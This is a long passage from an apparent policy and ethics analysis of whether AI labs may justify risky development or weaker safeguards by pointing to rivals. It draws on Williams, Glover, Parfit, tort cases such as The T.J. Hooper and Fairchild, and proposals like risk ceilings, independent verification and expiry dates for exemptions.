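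In February, Karnofsky predicted that a company that stopped work and raised the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money. Anthropic disclosed its delay in its prospectus and then raised $81.3 billion in November, in what UA.News describes as the largest stock market listing in history. When Amodei announced the delay to the public on 30 November, the shares rose about 7%, though Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy them that day for other reasons. Even so, investors did not punish this short delay, and the prediction now looks too pessimistic for delays of that length.

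Six weeks is also very short compared with the one or two extra years that Amodei wants. It would take nearly nine such delays to gain one year. Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Neither company has shown that it could stop for a year.

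Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that even a year or two would not be enough, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. His group proposes that developers pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, with negotiations to follow. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

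Like the short first step described above, this plan begins with an unconditional pause and follows it with a conditional one. Amodei rejects it, calling a halt or pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he and Lifland disagree less about China's ambitions than about how long safety research needs. If it needs a year, the American companies might gain most of that time by slowing down together, but no American law can provide ten years.

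#### What governments did

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls but not the pace of development. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials met the signatories again in early December. By the end of 2026 the companies are supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking how safe their models are, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If the auditors are independent, they could later help verify a slowdown, so the accord might provide part of the mechanism that the employees asked for in July.

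On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and let the government block dangerous training runs or releases. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said developers should prove their safeguards before each further step. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wanted common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay by proposing rules for all developers and did not announce a matching delay.

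*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones cannot. His objection would be weaker against a law that applied only to the few developers at the frontier. Such a law might let smaller companies catch up during the slowdown, though, so it would have to cover them as they neared the frontier.

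The companies have publicly asked for rules, which supports the claim that they are stuck in a race they would rather leave. It does not prove the claim, because a company can safely ask for a law it expects Congress to reject. They have also continued to develop their models while they wait. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) criticises Anthropic for racing to superintelligence in order to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and so encouraging others to join both races.

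The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel, which could prevent one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack but commits neither to a slower pace. He also wants America to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while it negotiates. The restrictions lengthen the lead that would allow American companies to slow down, but they may also convince China's leaders that a slowdown is meant to keep them behind. Like Birch in the earlier example, China is behind, so an agreement that freezes everyone's position will not appeal to it unless it comes to see the danger as America's labs do.

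## Whether a smaller risk than a rival's is an acceptable risk

Until developers or governments agree to hold back, a careful lab can choose only for itself. In the hypothetical race used earlier to test the replacement argument, the lab's entry cut the total risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25.8%. Under premise 4, a developer may take an option that lowers total risk, so the lab may enter.

A risk can be smaller than the alternative and still be enormous. If a disease kills 30% of the people who catch it and the only known operation kills 25.8% of patients, a surgeon should probably operate on someone who has the disease. The operation would still be dangerous, so the hospital would keep looking for a better one, and no surgeon would perform it on a healthy person.

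The surgeon has found the least bad option available, but it is plainly not safe enough. People use "acceptable" to mean both "the best available" and "safe enough". A lab that calls a 25.8% risk acceptable because the alternative was 30% therefore sounds as though its work is done, when it has shown only that it had no better option.

A lab could say without contradiction that its plan is the least bad it can find and still far too dangerous. It would then have to explain what it was doing to find a better one. Anthropic has accepted part of this duty by promising to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own models add little to it.

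### A developer with no rivals

We can judge whether a risk is low enough by asking whether anyone would accept it if there were no rivals. In the invented race, the careful lab's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without rivals, the lab could wait and make the system safer first.

The developer would not wait forever, because waiting also does harm. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, and AI might help cure some of the diseases that kill them. We can generously assume that AI would prevent every death. We also assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that each year of safety work removes a third of the remaining risk.

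| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Removed by the last year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 4.4% | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 3.0% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 6 | 1.3% | 0.7 points |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more than 0.75 percentage points of risk. The lab would therefore wait five years and launch with a risk of about 2%. It would wait longer if it also cared about people not yet born, and launch sooner if safety research stalled without bigger models to study, as Anthropic has argued it might.

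A sole developer might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe, but not 15%. Only competition could justify the other 13 percentage points. A lab with real rivals may still be justified in continuing, just as the surgeon may be justified in performing a dangerous operation, but the justification depends heavily on its claims about those rivals. If they turn out to be years behind, or would have stopped if asked, the lab has run a risk about seven times as large as the one it could have justified.

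### What the heads of the labs have said

Some heads of AI labs have given odds in public. On the Logan Bartlett podcast in October 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said there was a 25% chance that things would go really badly. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to give a number on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 but called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Sam Altman, who has described the outcome more readily than the odds, said in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

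These are guesses. Musk was talking about extinction, while Amodei's figure covers a wider range of disasters. Both were talking about AI as a whole, not their own companies' models, so neither figure measures the risk a lab thinks it is adding. Still, a 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, and British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death unacceptable at a hundredth of that.

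Several of these men have also said they would go more slowly if they could. Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and produce more things like AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Amodei said at the same gathering that he would prefer a slower timetable, but that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him.

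The heads of at least two leading labs say they are taking a risk that they would not take if they had no rivals. This is candid, and it is some evidence that an agreement would suit them. But the claim is easy to make, because nobody can test it by removing the rivals. The closest thing to a test was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. That counts in Anthropic's favour, although the company was small then and had few investors to satisfy.

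Some statements do not fit the replacement argument. For example, premise 4 does not support Musk's remark at the launch of a new model in July 2025 that he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example of the replacement argument in 1973, in a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, an abridged version for students, describes the case. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and no job, and the strain is harming his family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older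 man replies that the laboratory's work will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to a man without such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, will tell George to take the job and will think the answer obvious. Bernard Williams doubted that it was right, because he thought each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than for what other people do. If George takes the post, developing weapons becomes his own work, which he plans and carries out. If the keener man takes it, the research is not George's work, even though George could have slowed it.

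Bernard Williams connected this with integrity, by which he meant that a person's actions and convictions belong together. On the utilitarian view, George must treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, and drop it when another man's ambitions change which choice has the best outcome. Williams thought that nobody could hold a deep conviction in that way.

Bernard Williams did not think that people should always refuse to do a lesser evil. In one of his examples, a traveller called Jim comes upon a captain who is about to execute twenty innocent people. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian, who would have Jim shoot, was probably right, though not obviously so. Jim would save nineteen people who are standing in front of him, the captives are begging him to accept, and he would not be making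 a career of killing.

A careful lab would work on something dangerous every day for years, as George would, and it hopes to save many lives, as Jim does. But many founders of labs are not opposed to AI, so working on it does not violate their convictions as working at the weapons laboratory would violate George's. The objection applies more strongly to a researcher who believes that nobody should be building such systems yet, but who joins a lab because a less worried person would otherwise take the job.

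### Side effects of taking the job

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the scientist's excuse that someone else will do it in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which also appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He pointed out that if the excuse is good, almost every wrongdoer has one, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Yet he thought it was hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did.

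Glover separated the argument that someone else will do the harm anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered the second claim with a story in which 100 bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit seems to have hurt anyone, but all the bowls are empty. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, calls this the Principle of Divisibility.

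In the earlier example, ten developers each released small monthly updates. Each could truthfully report that no test had found a difference, though the risk more than tripled in a year. Under Glover's principle, each developer is responsible for about a tenth of the increase.

The principle does not help with George, because if he refuses, another chemist will do all of the harm. Glover instead looked at the side effects of taking the job. George might find more useful work elsewhere, but the keener man probably would not look for any if he lost the post. Accepting would make the research a little more respectable among colleagues who value George's opinion. Refusing on principle might discredit it a little, and would leave him free to campaign against it without looking hypocritical. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to keep up a pretence for years, and Glover doubted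 that people can confine that sort of dishonesty to one part of their lives.

For an AI lab these effects are larger, and some count against building frontier AI while others count in favor. Glover remarked that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter far more than one by an obscure scientist, and Anthropic's founders were closer in prominence to Russell than to George. Their decision to build frontier AI made it easier for other people who feared the technology to tell themselves that building it was respectable. But a campaigner who had refused to build AI would probably not have won the pledge on embedded evaluators that Amodei got from Altman.

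Glover accepted that side effects will sometimes favour taking the job, for instance when the scientist is unknown, has a large family and can find no other work. He did not think this counted against judging by consequences. He considered a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave man may see a lie rule the world but will not let it come through him. Glover admired people who live like this. But he thought that their refusal to take part usually harms others, and that we can admire a person's character without thinking he chose rightly.

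He also considered the objection that his view would be disastrous if everyone adopted it, since people reason badly when their interests are at stake. Part of his answer was that a morality can consistently require its followers to keep some of its conclusions secret. Even if that is right in general, it doesn't help here, because labs have published the replacement argument and raised money with it, and anyone who wants to start another lab can read it.

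### Harm that several people cause together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference. If we judge each act only by its own effects, neither person did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit's solution was that an act that causes no harm by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

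Judging each lab only by its marginal risk also leaves part of the total risk unassigned. If two labs each have an independent 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99%, and each lab adds only 9 points to the risk the other already poses. Together they are held responsible for 18 points, and neither is held responsible for the remaining 81.

Parfit defined the group as the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He tested this with a case in which X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y would have killed him in any case, X and Y have together harmed him, and both acted wrongly. But Parfit thought Y would be doing what he ought to do if he acted only because the man was already dying and the act that killed him was the only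 way to save somebody else's life. X is then the only murderer, because Y would not have killed anyone without the poison.

Defenders of a careful lab compare it to Y in Parfit's example, who saves one person's life by an act that also kills someone X has already fatally poisoned. The comparison holds only if the lab would not have built the same system in a world without rivals (the sole-developer test). A lab that would have built it anyway, for the money or the scientific prize, belongs to the group that causes the harm. The comparison is also harder to make for a lab that helped start the race, because that lab helped create the danger it is responding to. If two labs each build only because the other does, neither can claim that a separate party played X's role, and the smallest group that could have prevented the harm is both labs together.

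Parfit argued against dividing harm or credit into equal shares. In one of his examples, four people on a platform can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If each of five rescuers got credit for 20 lives, the fifth would get more credit by joining, but ten people would die needlessly. So I should choose between my own options by comparing what happens if I act with what happens if I do not. But Parfit thought that someone who has made the best choice given what others are doing should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could have done better, and whether he could have persuaded it. This is the consequentialist case for a lab to press for joint restraint while it races, and the reasoning is much like that in Regan's puzzle of the two buttons.

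He also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail disastrously on any given day. But if there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 of these components, the industry takes that chance 100,000 times a day, and a disaster within ten days is more likely than not. Similarly, a developer that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of everyone dying adds 8 million deaths on average, so "marginal" is a poor description of the added risk.

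Four years later Parfit changed his mind about part of this. In a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that he had been mistaken to appeal to the effects of what groups do. He argued that people decide as individuals, and each should do whatever has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe. A group may have acted wrongly even though each member acted rightly, but only individuals can deserve blame, so if every member is blameless, nobody is to blame.

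Applied to AI, this is less of an excuse for everyone than it sounds, because it depends on what each person could reasonably expect. A gunman can rarely be certain that the other man will fire and hit. If there is a 5% chance that the other man will miss, pulling the trigger adds 5 percentage points to the victim's chance of dying, which is reason enough not to pull it. A lab is far less certain about its rivals than the gunman is about the other man. Petersson (2018) likewise argues that we can stop attributing harm to groups without changing our views about wrongness and responsibility as radically as we might expect.

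### Why a lab is not George

If a careful lab's entry lowers total risk from 30% to 25.8%, a consequentialist should tell it to go ahead and also to press for something better, though the answer depends on those figures. The comparison is easier in George's case because there is one post, and either he or the other man will fill it. A new lab does not replace a rival, so it has to offset the risk it adds. George has also been reliably told who would replace him and what that man is like, whereas a lab has to guess its rivals' schedule, how careless they are and how much it can influence them.

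George would earn a salary that his children need, whereas a lab's founders and investors may earn fortunes. They are also the people who estimate how much safer the world is with them in it. Their estimate may still be right, but an outsider should trust it less than a similar estimate from someone who stood to lose money by it.

Bernard Williams doubted that George could set a precedent, because George was not a public figure and other chemists had probably made up their minds already. He added that a precedent can have real effects even when it rests on a confusion, as when people copy an act without noticing that their own situation is different. AI labs are very public, so others are more likely to copy them in this way.

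People who believe in a strict duty not to harm others distinguish between the 15% risk a lab imposes on the public by building a system and the 30% risk a rival would impose. Most of them would not kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two, but in that case the person killed is not one of the two saved. In the invented race, the careful lab exposes people to a danger they would have faced anyway, and makes it smaller for every one of them. Many believers in the duty could accept that, for the same reason they might let Jim accept the captain's offer.

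They would have much more trouble with a competitor clause. When Alder weakens its filters because a rival's are weak, everyone's risk goes up by an amount that Alder considers small, and Alder keeps the money it saves. A person could therefore defend founding a careful lab and still think that the clause in its safety policy wrongs the public.

### The people who bear the risk

Jim's prisoners beg him to accept, and the surgeon's patient signs a form. Nobody has asked the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

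A defender can say that the people exposed to the risk would accept it if asked, since any sensible person would choose a 25.8% risk over a 30% one. This is a good reply, but the answer depends on the options offered. The same person would prefer the 5% risk that two labs could have reached by both holding back. A lab that asks only whether people would rather face its model or a rival's leaves out that option and makes the rival's risk the baseline.

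People would also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A 40-year-old with an incurable disease might accept a 15% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while her neighbour with a newborn baby might refuse 1%. In ordinary medicine each could decide for herself, but a decision about whether to build a dangerous AI applies to both, so one person's consent doesn't cover the other.

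Governments usually decide for everyone whether a risk is acceptable, and labs can fairly say that no government has told them to stop. But this is weak evidence of public consent, because legislators depend heavily on the companies for information about the danger, and in 2026 the companies themselves were complaining that governments had done too little.

### The careless virus laboratory

David Krueger, objecting to marginal risk on LessWrong, drew a comparison with research that makes viruses more infectious or deadly. He asked readers to imagine running a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, then learning that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thought it obvious that this does not make their own conduct any better. He allowed that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubted that many people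 would accept it from someone who was putting everyone's life at risk.

The arithmetic supports his argument. A laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month has an 11.4% chance of starting one within a year. With two such laboratories, the chance of a pandemic is 21.4%. Your laboratory therefore adds 10 percentage points to the risk, almost as much as it would if the other careless laboratory did not exist.

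Biologists sometimes reason about marginal risk. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk of one more may seem fairly low, while work on a new pathogen is more likely to look unacceptable. The difference from AI development is that biosecurity researchers work under strict regulatory oversight. Comparing risks helps decide whether another well-run laboratory may open, and inspectors still check that laboratory.

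AI labs can reply, as one of Krueger's readers did, that their work improves the odds. In the virus example, your laboratory might also be developing a vaccine. If the vaccine halves the chance that an escape from either laboratory becomes a pandemic, the yearly risk with both open is 11.3%, almost the same as if yours had never existed. Your laboratory does good overall only if the vaccine does better than that.

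If the laboratory does do better, that is a reason to keep it open, but it does not justify leaving its security as it is. The vaccine work does not depend on the broken locks, so fixing them would let the public have the vaccine with a smaller risk. The reply therefore works for the replacement argument if the numbers are right, but it works for a competitor clause only if the lab can show that it could not do its useful work with stronger safeguards.

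### "Others do it too" in court

Defendants have often told courts that they were no worse than their competitors. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges lost two of the barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains had missed the forecasts that led others to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

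Radio receivers were cheap and reliable, and the danger was well known. If a cheap filter would stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, a court that followed Hand could find a developer negligent for leaving it out, even if no other developer used one. The case is less useful against a lab that lacks a safeguard nobody yet knows how to build.

Hand still gave weight to industry practice, because he thought common prudence was usually reasonable prudence. English courts have long protected doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, but since 1997 they have also required that opinion to stand up to logical analysis. A practice carries weight when the people who follow it have thought carefully about the patients. Pointing to a rival that removed its filters to save money would therefore be a weak defence for an AI developer.

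Another defence is that the harm would have happened anyway. Normally a claimant must prove that she would not have been injured if the defendant had been careful. Arthur Fairchild died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers exposed him to asbestos. Medical science could not show which exposure had caused the cancer, so his widow could not prove this against any one of them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employers liable because each had broken its duty and materially increased his risk.

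In a later asbestos case, *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the claimant's mother had worked for one careless employer and had also breathed the small amount of asbestos in the air of her town. The judge estimated that her work had raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18%, from about 24 in a million to 28. The background risk was therefore about six times the risk her work had added, but the Supreme Court still held the employer liable.

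Williams and colleagues apply the idea to AI by imagining a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to make him ill. Each company can say that he would have fallen ill even without its mine, as each of Parfit's gunmen could. Some courts would hold all five companies liable, and the same might happen to developers whose models all contributed to one person's injury. Williams and colleagues call this a real risk for companies in principle, but they don't attempt a full legal analysis.

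Applying the *Fairchild* rule to AI developers may remain a matter of principle for some time. English courts have kept the rule narrow, mostly to asbestos disease, and nobody knows whether they would extend it to an attack planned with two chatbots. The employers in *Fairchild* had also broken a duty before the question of causation arose, whereas what a developer owes to strangers attacked by its users is far less settled. Negligence law compensates people only after they are hurt, which is little help in a pandemic and none in an extinction. For risks that large, the duties that matter are those legislatures impose in advance.

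## Rules that limit how far a comparison can go

A rule written in advance, in a company's policy or in law, can limit what a comparison may excuse, specify which rival counts, or require somebody other than Alder to check the facts. It does not have to forbid comparison, because if attackers can already get everything Alder's model offers from a rival's, Alder should know that before it spends money on filters.

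### An absolute ceiling

A regulator could let Alder compare itself with anyone, as long as the absolute risk from its model stays below a fixed limit, say a 2% chance of an attack each year. Alder's model would fail because its risk is 3%.

The limit must apply to the risk that Alder's model would pose if its rivals did not exist. If it applied to total risk, Alder would fail even after closing down, because the rival's model alone brings the total to 4%. If it applied to the risk Alder adds to that total, Alder would pass, because its model adds 0.2 points, but the standard would again depend on the careless rival.

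A limit of this kind answers the objection that relative standards permit risks nobody would accept from a sole developer. It also restricts how far standards can fall, though they can still fall as far as the limit.

Several developers can each stay under a risk ceiling and together exceed it. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Keeping the total at 1% would mean allowing each company about 0.1%, which no company can arrange alone, and an eleventh company could enter only if the others gave up part of their share.

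A ceiling on risk is hard to apply, mainly because nobody can reliably calculate the probabilities involved. In practice it usually becomes a minimum standard for safeguards, such as Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. A fixed minimum allows more risk as models become more dangerous.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set minimum standards for every safety framework and review them in regular cycles. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if research produced something better, but it could never let the public's safety margin fall below that of the previous cycle. A regulator that overestimated a danger would therefore have trouble correcting its mistake. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed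 it, which limits how long such a mistake could last.

Anthropic wants the government to enforce something like a ceiling on risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that officials should have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model whose risk of causing a catastrophe is "significant". Someone would still have to decide how large a risk counts as "significant".

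#### Promises that don't depend on rivals

A company can also make unconditional promises that burden it much less than a ceiling would. For example, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic promise minimum safety staffing and board approval. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains neither promise.

If Alder promised to keep 100 people on safety and then grew from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, the share working on safety would fall from 10% to 5% without Alder breaking its word. A promise to keep 10% of researchers on safety would require 200 people after the same growth. Neither promise limits the risk from Alder's models, but either would make it harder for Alder to neglect safety quietly during a race.

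These suggestions are the closest thing to a sequel to GovAI's October 2025 brief. Williams and colleagues had promised further briefs on how the industry and governments could deal with comparisons between competitors, but those do not appear to have come out by December 2026. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the original analysis, along with work on how independent reviewers could check whether companies keep their commitments.

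### Comparison with the strongest rival

Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs about the same. Williams and Freund call this a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it. Like limits based on the cleanest power stations, the promise answers the objection about falling standards because a careless company cannot lower a standard that depends on the best one.

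Amodei describes an informal version of this in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. The method also works only for practices that candidates can see, and few would know how well a company protects its model weights.

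Under ARI's proposal, if one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, a regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. ARI does not want the regulator simply to average what companies already do.

Under such a rule, a developer might avoid demonstrating an expensive safeguard, because it would then have to keep using it forever. Developers might also agree not to outdo one another, as German carmakers did over diesel exhaust. A rich company could have the opposite motive, to develop safeguards its smaller rivals cannot afford.

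Even the best company's safeguards may be far too weak. If the safest lab's system carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a rule that brings every lab up to its level still leaves each lab's system with a 15% risk. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic's hope of a "race to the top", because he thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate".

### Publishing the absolute risk as well

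A company can publish its absolute risk beside its marginal risk, as Anthropic must in its Risk Reports when they rely on a comparison. Publishing both makes it harder to imply that a large danger is small because the company adds little to it.

Marginal figures can leave out most of the danger. Alder's model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 4% to 4.2%, so Alder could report an addition of 0.2 points. With only Alder's model, the chance would be 3%, so the rival could report an addition of 1.2 points. Together they would report 1.4 points, although the chance has risen by 3.2 points since 2023. The other 1.8 points would appear in neither report unless the companies also published their absolute risks.

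A report could also include the risk if all developers held back, which is 1.5% in Alder's case. The comparison with a rival leaves this option out. No developer appears to publish such an estimate, and Anthropic requires only an account of its efforts to encourage regulation.

The risk figures would be guesses, and detailed explanations of them could show attackers where the safeguards are weak. A company facing lawsuits or nervous investors would be tempted to guess low. Mowshowitz finds the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI valuable, partly because they often embarrass the companies that write them. But he doubts that a law could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California that is separate from its own policy. Publishing a risk also doesn't reduce it unless someone responds.

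### Checking claims about rivals

With five careful rivals and a 10% chance of misjudging each, Alder had a 41% chance of wrongly finding at least one of them careless. Suppose Alder could act only if an outside reviewer agreed, and the reviewer also misjudged 10% of careful companies. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance of a false finding falls to 1% for each rival and about 5% overall. Outside checking therefore slows the fall in standards caused by these errors, but it doesn't help when a rival really is careless.

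The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's external reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and are free to publish criticism. Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. But these reviewers have no right to inspect the competitor that Anthropic compares itself with.

Under ARI's plan, federal teams would test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They would assess whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always decide for itself whether the frameworks are good enough.

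An outsider can measure an AI developer's acceleration correctly and still have no say in what follows from it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, which began an independent assessment of Anthropic in October, found the company's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, and it does not count a speed-up that merely keeps progress steady.

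Checking a rival's safeguards is expensive and slow. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators now inside the labs have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Companies would be even more wary of an inspector who also worked at a competitor. The inspector could reduce this problem by telling Alder only whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, not how they work.

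The rule also has to say what happens if the check is late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticises OpenAI's proposed federal law on this point. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Suppose eight developers each release a model every month, and one team needs six weeks for each evaluation. Four teams could evaluate about 35 of the year's 96 models, and the other 61 would be released unchecked. A competitor clause would be safer with the opposite rule, under which Alder would keep its strict safeguards until the examiner had confirmed its claim.

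### An expiry date for weaker safeguards

A competitor clause can turn one company's temporary lapse into a lasting change at other companies. Suppose a rival switches off its filters in January and restores them in June. If Alder weakened its own filters in response, it may have no rule requiring it to restore them, and other companies can now cite Alder to justify weakening theirs.

An expiry date would end Alder's exemption after six months unless Alder proved its case again. In the earlier example, 40 would-be attackers a year know only Alder's model. An average of 0.4 of them get help under strict safeguards and 8 under basic ones. If the exemption expired after six months, Alder would help an average of 4.2 attackers in the first year and 0.4 in each later year, instead of 8 every year.

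No frontier developer appears to have adopted a rule that puts a time limit on exemptions from its precautions. Existing time limits mostly end the precautions instead. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model expires when the company loses its lead. In ARI's blueprint, an emergency government order to halt a dangerous activity lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. That limit makes sense because officials could abuse the power. Companies can abuse exemptions too, so it would make sense for an exemption to end unless the company makes its case again.

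The drawbacks are repeated testing and some disruption for customers, whose harmless requests might be accepted in spring and refused in autumn. Renewal could also become a formality. An expiry date is useless once a developer has released a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. If the careless rival's model is open-weight, Alder's reason for the exemption may never go away, and Alder could renew it indefinitely.

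### A duty to seek regulation

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to press for American regulation if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. This design answers the objection about collective restraint most directly, because a company that cited pressure from its rivals would have to try to relieve that pressure for everyone.

The current policy instead requires the company to describe what it did to encourage regulation. A company could meet this requirement by reporting that it had done very little. OpenAI's four conditions include no similar requirement.

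Lobbying is cheap for a large company and easy to do insincerely. A better duty would require the company to support a specific rule that would bind it more tightly than its present policy does. Amodei's November proposal meets this test in one respect. It would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, while Anthropic now waits only 14. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he says obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

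Even a sincere company may fail to persuade a legislature, and it could keep its weaker safeguards in the meantime. Combining the duty with an expiry date would at least make the company explain at each renewal what it had asked for and what had happened.

### What the law allows

#### Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The Code's commitment to protect model weights from theft includes an explicit comparison with other developers. A company does not have to meet this commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

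Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may compare itself with its competitors on safety measures such as filters. Under the Code, companies are to define what risk they will accept and go ahead only if a model meets their criteria. This resembles an absolute ceiling, except that each company sets its own. A company might try to include its rivals' conduct in its criteria, and European regulators would then have to decide whether to accept that.

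The Code also allows a narrower comparison. If a new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, the company can skip some requirements, such as bringing in independent evaluators. Normally, a risk assessment must have found the reference model's risks acceptable, and the company must know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards. Companies seldom know enough about a competitor's closed models, so Alder could use the provision for a small update to its own product, but rarely by comparing its model with a careless rival's.

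#### American states

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It sets no maximum risk and does not forbid competitor clauses in a framework. A company could therefore be obeying the law even if it lowered its safeguards under a clause it had already published. If it materially changed its framework, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could get into legal trouble if it falsely claimed that a rival was careless.

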